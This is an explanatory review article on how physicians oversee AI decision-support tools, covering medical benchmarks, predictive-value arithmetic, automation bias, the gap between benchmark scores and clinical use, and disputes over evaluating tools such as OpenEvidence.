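# Clinician oversight of AI decision support: how physicians judge model performance and review model output

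## Decision-support tools, benchmark tests and clinician oversight

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Clinicians include physicians, who are medical doctors, as well as nurses and anyone else who treats patients. Hospitals have had decision support for decades, mostly as warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Newer tools run on large language models, of which ChatGPT is the best-known example. These programs learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions, summarize records and draft letters in ordinary prose.

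Developers and hospitals usually defend using these models in medicine by saying that the models score well on medical tests and that a clinician checks their output. High scores suggest that errors will be rare, and the clinician should catch the few that occur. Whether this works depends on what the tests measure and on how physicians respond to advice from a program that is fluent and usually correct.

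### What the tools do in a consultation

Tyler Jager, a reporter for the Provincetown Independent, told Geist (2026), in *Outer Cape Health Services clinicians use AI tools in patient care*, that clinicians at a community health provider on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, use two AI tools in their everyday work. Abridge, an AI scribe, records appointments and turns the recordings into clinical notes. OpenEvidence is a search tool that lets license holders ask open-ended questions about which drug or test to choose, or what might be causing a symptom.

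Suppose a patient comes in with a cough that has lasted two months. The scribe runs in the background while the patient and physician talk. The physician types the patient's age, history and findings into the question-answering tool and gets back a list of possible causes, with reasons and suggested tests. After the visit, a model drafts the note, a message telling the patient what happens next, and perhaps a referral letter. The physician can edit or discard any of it.

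A model's answer about dosing may be false. A list of diagnoses may leave out the right one, which is harder to spot than a wrong entry because nothing on the screen looks odd. A note may contain a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no support in its source, and the next clinician to open the record will probably take it as fact. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a Digital Medicine Society background paper for a meeting of the American Medical Association, reports that AI scribes cut documentation time by 31 to 47% in pilot projects. It also reports that they can put factual errors into the record and that they give clinicians the new task of reading and correcting drafts.

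In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) recount that older decision support, through the 1990s and after, consisted largely of hand-written rules, such as showing a warning if a patient takes drug A and the physician orders drug B. These systems checked interactions, helped with doses and raised an alert when a value crossed a threshold. They did not adapt, gave no estimate of uncertainty, and often needed a human to sort out cases the rules did not cover. But a physician could see which rule had fired and decide in a second or two whether it applied.

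Single-purpose models fall between those rules and today's language models. They learn from data but do one job. An image reader checks a photograph of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A sepsis model scans the medical record for early signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Kansas Health System has worked with early-warning models for more than a decade, according to KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026), and clinics in the city now also use note-taking apps.

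A hospital can count how often a sepsis alarm was right because the alarm either sounds or stays silent. Written advice is harder to check because one paragraph may contain a dozen claims, and a single wrong one reads as smoothly as the rest. The wording of the question can also change the answer. The Digital Medicine Society describes a further problem with newer systems that generate a hypothesis, then suggest tests, then draw up a plan. An early mistake carries forward, and the finished plan can be coherent but clinically wrong.

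### Three kinds of medical benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers and buyers compare models. The oldest medical benchmarks for language models consist of exam questions. MedQA, for instance, draws on medical licensing exams. A typical item is a vignette (a short written patient case) followed by a question and several possible answers, one of them correct. The score is the share of items the model gets right. A computer can do the marking, and anyone can compare the result with the pass mark for humans.

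A second kind of benchmark grades replies in conversations. Physicians read an exchange between a model and a patient or clinician and list what a good reply should include and what it must avoid. For example, the reply should ask about chest pain, or it should not recommend a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Each criterion carries points. A grader, often another language model, marks the reply against the list, and the score is the share of available points. OpenAI's HealthBench works this way. The format is closer to how people use the tools, but the score depends on the physicians' judgment in writing the criteria and on the grader's reliability.

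The third kind of benchmark uses patient records, either real ones with names removed or realistic imitations. The model may have to find a fact in years of notes, summarize a hospital stay, or choose the next test. Scorers compare its output with the record or with the view of an expert panel. Unlike examination vignettes, records are long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory. Scores tend to fall as tasks become less like examinations. The Digital Medicine Society cites scores of 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge and 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making tasks.

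### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a tool that sorts patients by whether they have a condition. If 2% of patients have the condition, a program that answers "no" every time is 98% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Raising one usually lowers the other. If a hospital sets its sepsis alarm to sound at a lower risk score, it will catch more cases but also have more false alarms.

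When an alarm goes off, a clinician needs to know how likely it is that the patient has the condition. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine it, because it also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 2% of 1,000 patients have the condition, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 18 patients and wrongly flag 98, giving a positive predictive value of about 16%.

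| | Tool positive | Tool negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Condition absent | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 20 patients with the condition, the tool flags 18. Of the 980 without it, the tool wrongly flags 98. That makes 116 positive results, of which 18 are true: about 16%. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

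where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. A physician who took the 90% for the chance that a positive result is true would overestimate it almost sixfold. With the same tool in a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the positive predictive value rises to about 69%. Nothing about the software has changed. Negative results, meanwhile, are very reliable in the first setting, since 882 of 884 are correct, though most of that comes from the rarity of the condition.

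A model that gives probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, among all the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for example if it doubles every patient's estimated risk. Calibration also applies to a language model that states its confidence in its answers. If it is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, a clinician who relies on the stated confidence will check its answers too little.

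Free-text output often can't be scored as simply positive or negative, so the test's designers have to decide what counts as correct. If a model lists five possible diagnoses, they might give credit when the true one appears anywhere on the list, or only when it comes first. The same model can have quite different accuracy under these two rules.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Clinicians can rely on decision support too much or too little. Automation bias means accepting automated advice with less scrutiny than it needs. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Under-reliance means giving correct automated advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

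Over-reliance and under-reliance are both older than language models. Wong and colleagues give two examples of over-reliance. Image readings can get worse when clinicians rely too heavily on radiology software that marks suspicious spots, and software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did severe harm while its operators trusted the automation. Their example of under-reliance is alert fatigue. Hospital systems produce so many medication warnings of so little relevance that clinicians override a large share of them, including useful ones. The arithmetic above shows how reasonable people come to ignore alarms. If roughly five in six are false, a nurse quickly learns that the next one is probably false too, but 18 patients in that example depend on her still taking alarms seriously.

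Wong and colleagues represent the right amount of trust as a diagonal on a graph, with a system's actual trustworthiness on one axis and the user's perception of it on the other. Points above the line represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust. The graph is useful for describing general attitudes, but physicians must decide whether to trust each recommendation. For them, calibrated reliance means following advice where it is likely to be right and checking it where it is likely to be wrong.

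If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician follows it in 90 of the 100, chosen at random, her overall trust matches the model's accuracy. But on average she will accept nine of the ten wrong recommendations and reject nine correct ones. To do better, she needs some sign, in the patient or in the output, of which recommendations are wrong.

### The purpose of clinician review

Clinician review is a clinician's check of a model's output, before or after it affects a patient. The reviewer should notice false statements, add information the model lacked (the patient's appearance, a remark made in the corridor, a test result still on paper) and stop anything harmful from going further. Review also keeps a licensed person answerable for the decision. Lawmakers have begun to rely on clinician review. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* mentions a new California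 law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools.

Patients also appear to want clinicians to oversee AI, and much of the public's acceptance of it depends on doctors actually being able to override its decisions. The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America surveyed 5,330 US adults, and 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, HealthDay). Only 9% wanted AI to make such decisions with no doctor reviewing them.

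People in the field often call this arrangement "human in the loop." The Digital Medicine Society objects that the phrase describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee oversight. A clinician can supervise a model only with enough time to review its output, enough information to judge it, and the authority to overrule it, and many current installations do not consistently provide all three. Clinics buy scribes and drafting tools to save time, but careful review takes up some of the time saved.

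### How widely clinicians use the tools

Alongside its survey of patients, the West Health-Gallup center polled 1,007 clinicians, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. West Health released the results in November 2026. Thompson reported that 89% of the clinicians had used AI for work in the past year and 20% had received formal training in it, so at least 69% had used AI at work without formal training.

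In Thompson's breakdown by task for primary care doctors, 78% had used AI to look up information about medications and 76% about symptoms and conditions. Some 53% had used it to review test results or images, 50% to write clinical notes, 49% to prepare instructions or visit summaries for patients, and 45% to record and transcribe appointments. More doctors had therefore used AI for tasks where its answer can directly inform a decision than for paperwork, despite the publicity around AI scribes.

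Other surveys also show AI use rising, but at different levels. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) by the American Medical Association (AMA), over 80% of the 1,692 US physicians surveyed used AI professionally in early 2026, about double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. That is far below Gallup's figures for looking up drugs and symptoms, but the AMA asked about a narrower task and polled all specialties.

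AI use is more modest worldwide. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 49% used an AI tool for work, according to Rai in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Among those users, 56% frequently or always used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, compared with 34% for tools made for clinical work. A hospital that tests and approves one clinical product may therefore know little about the model its staff actually use.

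All of these are self-reports, and "use" covers everything from a daily habit to a single try. They count how many clinicians have a model available but don't measure how much its answers affected their decisions. That depends on several steps. Physicians, or the hospitals that buy for them, treat a model's benchmark score as evidence of how good the model is. Their interpretation of the score influences how much weight a physician gives to a recommendation about a particular patient. Review can then catch a bad recommendation or let it through, and may discard a good one, which can affect the result for the patient.

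## What a benchmark score leaves out

Language models now do very well on medical exams, but whether they perform "at expert level" depends on the exam. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a test of fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. The best model got about 95% right on questions from the US licensing exam, compared with 87% for human experts. It scored only marginally higher than the experts on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, and below their 90% on MedMCQA, which draws on entrance exams for Indian medical schools.

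A physician who reads a benchmark score wants to know how well the model will perform in her own clinic. The difference between a model's performance on a benchmark and in use is called the evaluation-deployment gap, and it can be very large.

### The gap as a sum of assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that the gap comes from assumptions that benchmark designers leave unstated, more than from poor test design. An exam question, for instance, works only if whoever asks it supplies all the relevant facts. They write the gap for a model f as

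R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γ_a,

where R_D is performance in deployment, R_B is performance on the benchmark, and Γ_a is the contribution of assumption a. If performance means accuracy and the model does worse in use, the left side is negative. Raman and colleagues give the contributions simply as the number of percentage points lost. If every assumption held, the contributions would be close to zero and the benchmark score would be a good forecast.

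They divide the assumptions into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversations themselves, such as who writes the questions and whether the model gets one message or several. A hospital can test these by comparing a sample of real exchanges with the benchmark's. Formally, the test is whether pairs of prompts and responses have the same distribution in both. If they differ, designers can write a more realistic benchmark.

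Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the model replies. No collection of conversations, however realistic, contains that information, so researchers need behavioral experiments or patient data.

| Assumption behind the benchmark | Type | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users write queries like those in the test | Task | Compare a sample of real queries with the test's |
| One message is enough | Task | Compare single messages with longer exchanges |
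| The model's answer is the final decision | Outcome | Observe what users decide after reading it |
| The measured result stands in for patients' health | Outcome | Compare the two in earlier studies or a new trial |

In a clinic trial by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers liked notes written with a model's help but did not get better at choosing which patients to test.

The sum is only approximate, because the size of each contribution depends on the order in which researchers relax the assumptions. A model might handle a patient's clumsy wording or a long conversation, but fail when the two are combined. Whichever assumption the researchers relax second will then seem responsible for most of the loss. Raman and colleagues therefore use the contributions as a rough guide to what to test first. If relaxing an assumption causes a large loss in several different orders, that assumption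 is probably important.

### From 95% to 34% in the Oxford trial

Their worked example uses data from a randomized trial at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults online in 2024 and gave them vignettes about ten common medical situations. Participants chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. Physicians had listed the relevant conditions beforehand, and an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the list.

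The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the complete vignettes, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Raman and colleagues reanalyzed the trial's data to estimate two steps between these results.

| Setting | Relevant condition identified | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, complete vignette | 95% | |
| Model alone, one query written by a participant | 83% | 12 |
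| Model in a conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses, of 12 and 19 points, come from task assumptions and total 31 points. Introducing conversations before participants' wording might have changed the size of each loss but not their sum, since the start and end points would be the same. The remaining 30 points come from outcome assumptions. By this estimate, a better benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap in advance. Raman and colleagues warn that the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and the nearly even split here depends on relaxing the task assumptions first.

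Part of the final loss also comes from the scoring. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and any correct one would count in the third row. Participants wrote down only 1.33 on average, so they had fewer chances to be right. They also weren't good at choosing, since the conditions in their final answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions (38.7% correct, compared with 34.0%).

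The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used models. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, but the models were much weaker at that task than at naming conditions, scoring 56.3% when tested alone.

Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models on the corresponding vignettes. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the vignettes.

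These users were lay people, and physicians should do better at the steps where lay users struggled. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. A physician knows that it matters how suddenly a headache came on, and will probably mention it. She is also more likely to pick the right entry from a list of possible diagnoses. The 12-point and 30-point losses are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap for physicians. The study also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

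Physicians, like the study's participants, choose what the model sees and decide what to do with its answer. A test without a user can't measure either step. Physicians may fail differently, such as by dismissing a correct suggestion, and trials of physicians using models have measured this directly. Sensitivity to wording is a problem for anyone who types messages to a model. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

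Models can also perform worse than their benchmark scores suggest when no lay user is involved. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, who gave models patient information from MIMIC-IV, a large database of real hospital records. The models performed up to 15% worse than they did on licensing exams. Unlike an exam question, which supplies everything at once, information about a real patient arrives in pieces and may never be complete.

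### Familiar questions and tidied cases

A model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. Popular benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, and can end up in training data. If a model has memorized them, its score partly measures recall. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can rarely rule it out, because they don't know exactly what was in the training data.

The usual remedy for memorization is to write new questions. Bean and colleagues did so, and the models still named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so memorized answers can't explain all of their good results. But once someone publishes a new test, later models may memorize its answers too.

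Someone has also usually cleaned up the case before the model receives it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency department cases. Physicians had written even the sparse documentation from initial triage, and the researchers acknowledged relying on the "careful work of clinicians to curate and 'clean up' cases."

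Several of the article's authors, including its first, work for Atman Labs, and their objection is to software that sorts patients with little or no clinician involvement. The objection is weaker for decision support, because in ordinary use a clinician also tidies the case by examining the patient, deciding which complaints matter and writing them down in medical language. But the score then reflects the model and that clinician together, and a hurried colleague who types in half the facts may get a much worse answer.

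A physician who gives a model an incomplete history may not get a more cautious answer. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers cut the patient's history from complete to 20% complete. The share of cases in which a model's output indicated that it was too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the list of possible diagnoses didn't get any broader.

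The choice of cases also affects the score. In another study they discuss, an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases after the researchers excluded those in which the system's confidence was low. In the excluded cases, the match rate was 87.0%. Both figures are respectable, but a buyer who sees only the first will expect too much. Until recently, few evaluations used data from real patient care. Of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine published up to early 2024, only 5% did.

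### Averages that hide dangerous errors

An overall score can combine largely unrelated skills. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models averaged 0.976 out of 1 for clinical safety, 0.543 for clinical reasoning and 0.236 for decisions based on evidence. On realistic clinical scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant information and 0.160 for the final recommendation. In this test, a model that identified the facts of a case usually didn't go on to recommend the right treatment, though physicians might reasonably expect it to.

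An average score also counts all wrong answers equally. Two models that each get 95 of 100 cases right have the same accuracy, even if one makes five harmless mistakes about which follow-up leaflet to hand out and the other misses five heart attacks.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* by testing 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labeled every answer option in advance, and a model made a high-risk error if it chose a wrong option that could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay. The researchers also asked each question repeatedly and recorded dangerous overconfidence when a model kept giving the same wrong, high-risk answer.

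Each model answered under six conditions. In the first, it had only the question. In the next two, it also had a clinician's short explanation supporting the correct answer, either alone or with one distracting sentence added. In two more, it had material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gathered through a single search or through a multi-step search that ended in a written report. In the last, the researchers gave it as many retrieved passages as its input could hold. The averages for the first five conditions are below.

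| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Explanation with a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

The clinician's explanation improved every measure, but its writer knew the answer, so hospitals could not use it in practice. The realistic options are the two search methods. A hospital choosing between them on accuracy would pick multi-step search over a single search, but multi-step search produced slightly more high-risk errors and a clearly higher rate of dangerous overconfidence. Filling the input with retrieved text raised accuracy only to 74.0% and took 50% longer.

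The title somewhat overstates the divergence. In every row of the table, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk, so high-risk errors mostly fell as total errors fell. Overconfidence was less closely tied to accuracy. The study used only text questions from one specialty and models that an institution can run on its own computers.

The paper's most worrying result for clinicians may be that many models made high-risk errors on the same questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made such an error when given only the question. Asking a second model would often have produced the same kind of dangerous mistake. The models' consistency would not have warned anyone either. With only the question, their average consistency score was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk wrong ones.

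### How physicians' grading criteria work

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of written replies against physicians' criteria, contains 5,000 conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each.

In a hypothetical conversation about a sudden, severe headache, the criteria might award 10 points for sending the patient to emergency care, 8 for asking how quickly the pain began and 4 for explaining possible causes in plain language, and deduct 8 for suggesting a painkiller that is unsafe with the patient's other drugs. A reply that recommends emergency care and explains the causes earns 14 of 22 points, or 64%. One that asks about onset and explains the causes, but never mentions emergency care, earns 12 points, or 55%. The scores are close, though the second reply could lead to the patient's death. Giving emergency care more weight would have widened the gap.

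Two reasonable ways of grading can also give very different results. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *CardioBench*, built 2,263 tasks from the records of a cardiology department in Shanghai. For most of the tasks they scored replies twice, once by counting how many of the physicians' key points appeared and once by overall clinical quality. The two scores differed by about 53 points out of 100 on communication with patients, 52 on emergency treatment and 49 on treatment plans. The best model's overall score was 62.55, but that number combines the two methods and would change if the researchers weighted them differently. (The models also averaged 17% on five-option ethics questions, where blind guessing would get 20%. That suggests something odd about the questions or the marking.)

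Physicians don't agree very closely on individual answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of replies to questions in their own specialties. When two physicians judged the same pair, they agreed about 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and quality of sources, and was only 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the reply. The higher values would usually be considered fair at best, though Feng and colleagues call them "moderate to high."

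To save money, benchmark designers often replace physician judges with a language model. Feng and colleagues gave three models the same comparisons that physicians had judged. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians'. Pooling the three models' votes didn't solve the problem.

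### The dispute over OpenEvidence

All of this came up in a public argument in the summer of 2026. In June, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. It compared OpenEvidence, the search tool for clinicians, and the similar UpToDate Expert AI with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general-purpose models did better on all three of the study's tests.

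eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores on the first two. On licensing-exam questions, Google's Gemini got 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT got 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked at work. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, twelve physicians rated the replies without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models higher. This is consistent with the low agreement in Feng's study, since people can disagree about many individual replies and still prefer the same system over a hundred questions.

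OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. In its public reply, quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company said that general-purpose models had seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. It also said that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, and gave an example in which its tool scored 20% worse for lack of a particular email header. It pointed out, too, that the researchers had added the third test only after reviewers objected to the first two.

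The reviewers had objected. One wrote that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, that one of its models was the only grader, and that another was among the top performers. The researchers responded by grading with a panel of three models from different companies and adding the physicians' ratings. The reviewer thought this was an improvement but wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. The reviewer also noted that the researchers had queried the clinical tools through a web browser and the others through a direct software connection, which can affect the answers.

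*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence also claimed the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann answered that his team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. According to Kucharski, OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

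Feng's study then found the opposite, using 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer over GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence also led against Gemini and Claude, and on every other measure. The researchers weren't affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the surveys and paid the physicians.

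Physicians thus have two blinded studies with opposite results on which tool is better. One possible reason is that each study drew its questions from users of the kind of tool that won. The NYU Langone questions came from clinicians using a hospital version of GPT, while those in Feng's study came from OpenEvidence users. People learn which questions a tool answers well and ask it those. This can't be the full explanation, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead, by a smaller margin, on 187 HealthBench questions in Feng's study.

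In the NYU study, models graded HealthBench replies against fixed criteria, and OpenEvidence scored far below GPT. When physicians in another study compared replies to HealthBench questions side by side, they preferred OpenEvidence's. The studies used different model versions and selections of questions, but the grading method probably explains much of the reversal.

How a reply is presented can also affect its rating. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter reply in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when it gave the longer reply. In the NYU study, the reviewers' file shows no significant difference between systems in harmful content or hallucinations, so a higher rating there may reflect clarity more than safety.

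Neither result justifies using one tool for everything. Adam Rodman, a physician at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. That seems a sensible response to the evidence, though it rests on his experience and no one has tested it.

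### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks still take less effort to run and are easier to repeat than studies with human participants. Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 participants and about two months of data collection to test three models. Wind and colleagues obtained 40,800 answers without recruiting participants, and anyone with the questions and the models can repeat the work. A benchmark also lets researchers change one thing, such as the search method, while keeping everything else the same, which is nearly impossible in a busy clinic.

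Exam scores can rule out weak models before a patient is involved. If a model can't name the right diagnosis when it has every fact in a tidy paragraph, it's unlikely to do so from a rushed clinician's notes. Exam results also give some information about other abilities. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on exam questions and compared the resulting rankings with those from other benchmarks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 for HealthBench and 0.51 for a test of medical safety. At 0.5, ignoring ties, two rankings put about three out of four pairs of models in the same order.

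That correlation can help with a shortlist but is too weak to pick the best model. Exam scores would be of very little help to a hospital choosing an AI scribe. Tau fell to 0.34 for drafting clinical notes and was slightly negative for summarizing them, although neither result was statistically reliable.

An unrealistic test can make a model look worse than it is. Earlier in 2026, a study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. According to Kucharski, OpenAI replied that the model had been forced to choose an answer after one message and that about 85% of the failures came from a single scenario. When the company allowed free responses, over 80% of the apparently worrying cases produced a request for more information. OpenAI has a stake in the result, but a group at Macquarie University made a similar argument.

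### Proposed repairs

Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a short form, called a BenchmarkCard, with every benchmark. It states who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or several, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the designers measured. The designers fill it in once, and a hospital then marks which of these conditions hold on its own wards.

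The card for the Oxford trial's test of models working alone would list three conditions: experienced physicians wrote complete cases, the model received a single message, and its answer was final. A service for patients would meet nearly none of these conditions. A hospital clinic might do better, since physicians would write the queries, but the model's answer would not be final.

When the card shows a mismatch, Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages. The hospital first collects a modest sample of real exchanges and measures how much performance drops, then improves the model or the test until the drop is acceptable. It waits until then to pay for experiments on how people use the advice, and first tests the assumption most likely to matter. They expect the early stages to be affordable because a few samples can show a large drop. They acknowledge that no one has yet shown that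 BenchmarkCards lead hospitals to better decisions.

A more ambitious approach is to test the model in a simulated hospital. Using an imitation records system, the model has to gather information from the patient, order tests and wait for results before reaching a decision. This tests whether it can identify the information it needs, which an exam question already supplies. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss one such simulation with more than 500 emergency department cases. Its developers reported that the model outperformed physicians on a matched subset. However, much of the information had still been tidied beforehand, because the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries that clinicians had already written and the developers excluded cases with incomplete records.

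Tests that use simulated people have weaknesses too. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and their results on each vignette did not predict which vignettes real people would find hard. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten simulated participants chose the right course of action or none did. Developers can test a model on thousands of cases in a simulated hospital without risk to anyone, but they would need to check the simulated clinicians against real ones before using the simulation to predict how physicians will respond to advice.

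## What physicians require before they trust a system

To use a benchmark score, a physician needs to know what score would be good enough. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) put that question to Swedish physicians and the public. Both groups wanted AI to perform better than the people who do the work now. Other surveys suggest that, besides accuracy, physicians want to know what to do with a model's output and who will be responsible for mistakes.

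These studies record what people say about AI tools, often ones they have only imagined. Physicians may act differently with a recommendation in front of them and a patient waiting.

### The Swedish threshold survey

In spring 2025 the researchers mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire contained three vignettes. Two were about triage (deciding who needs urgent care) for patients with chest pain or a sore throat. The third was about spotting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each vignette stated how well humans do the task. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases they would let an AI miss and the largest number they would let it refer unnecessarily.

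In the chest pain vignette, a nurse referred 84 of 100 patients who had an emergency (84% sensitivity) and 66 of 100 who didn't need a referral (34% specificity). Physicians wanted an AI to refer at least 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals per 100 patients who didn't need one (50% specificity). In the other two vignettes, both groups also wanted the AI to do better than the human benchmark. Arvidsson and colleagues note that many existing systems fall short of these thresholds.

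*AI must outperform physicians*, the University of Gothenburg's summary of the study, attributes the difference between the groups to how they weigh missed cases against unnecessary tests. The chest pain figures don't clearly support that explanation. If physicians tolerated five missed emergencies to spare healthy people a hospital visit, we would expect them to have set a stricter limit on unnecessary referrals than the public did, but both groups set the same limit. Physicians may have tolerated the misses because they know from experience that no test catches everything.

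Nobody could confirm that a tool meets the public's standard of 100% sensitivity. If an AI refers all 300 emergencies in a trial, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a tool with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. A larger trial could rule out lower miss rates, but not every rate above zero. Reaching 100% sensitivity also doesn't make a tool useful. Arvidsson, a general practitioner, points out in the university's summary that a program could avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick.

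The random samples are a strength, since most surveys on AI in medicine recruit anyone willing to follow a link. But more than half of the physicians didn't reply, and those who did may have had stronger views on AI. The survey design may also have led physicians to set higher standards. They saw the nurse's results before giving their own numbers, and it would feel odd to give a worse figure. They could also ask for both fewer missed cases and fewer unnecessary referrals, even though reducing one usually increases the other.

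Some specialists set an even higher standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist before it is used to support diagnosis. Taken literally, this standard would rule out a tool that made fewer errors than almost every dermatologist.

### Should AI have to outperform people?

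One reason to hold software to a higher standard than a nurse is that people know less about how software fails. An experienced colleague can guess when a nurse might miss something, such as at the end of a long shift or when a patient plays down the pain. A language model's mistakes may follow no pattern the staff would recognize, as with the two similar messages about a brain hemorrhage in the Oxford trial.

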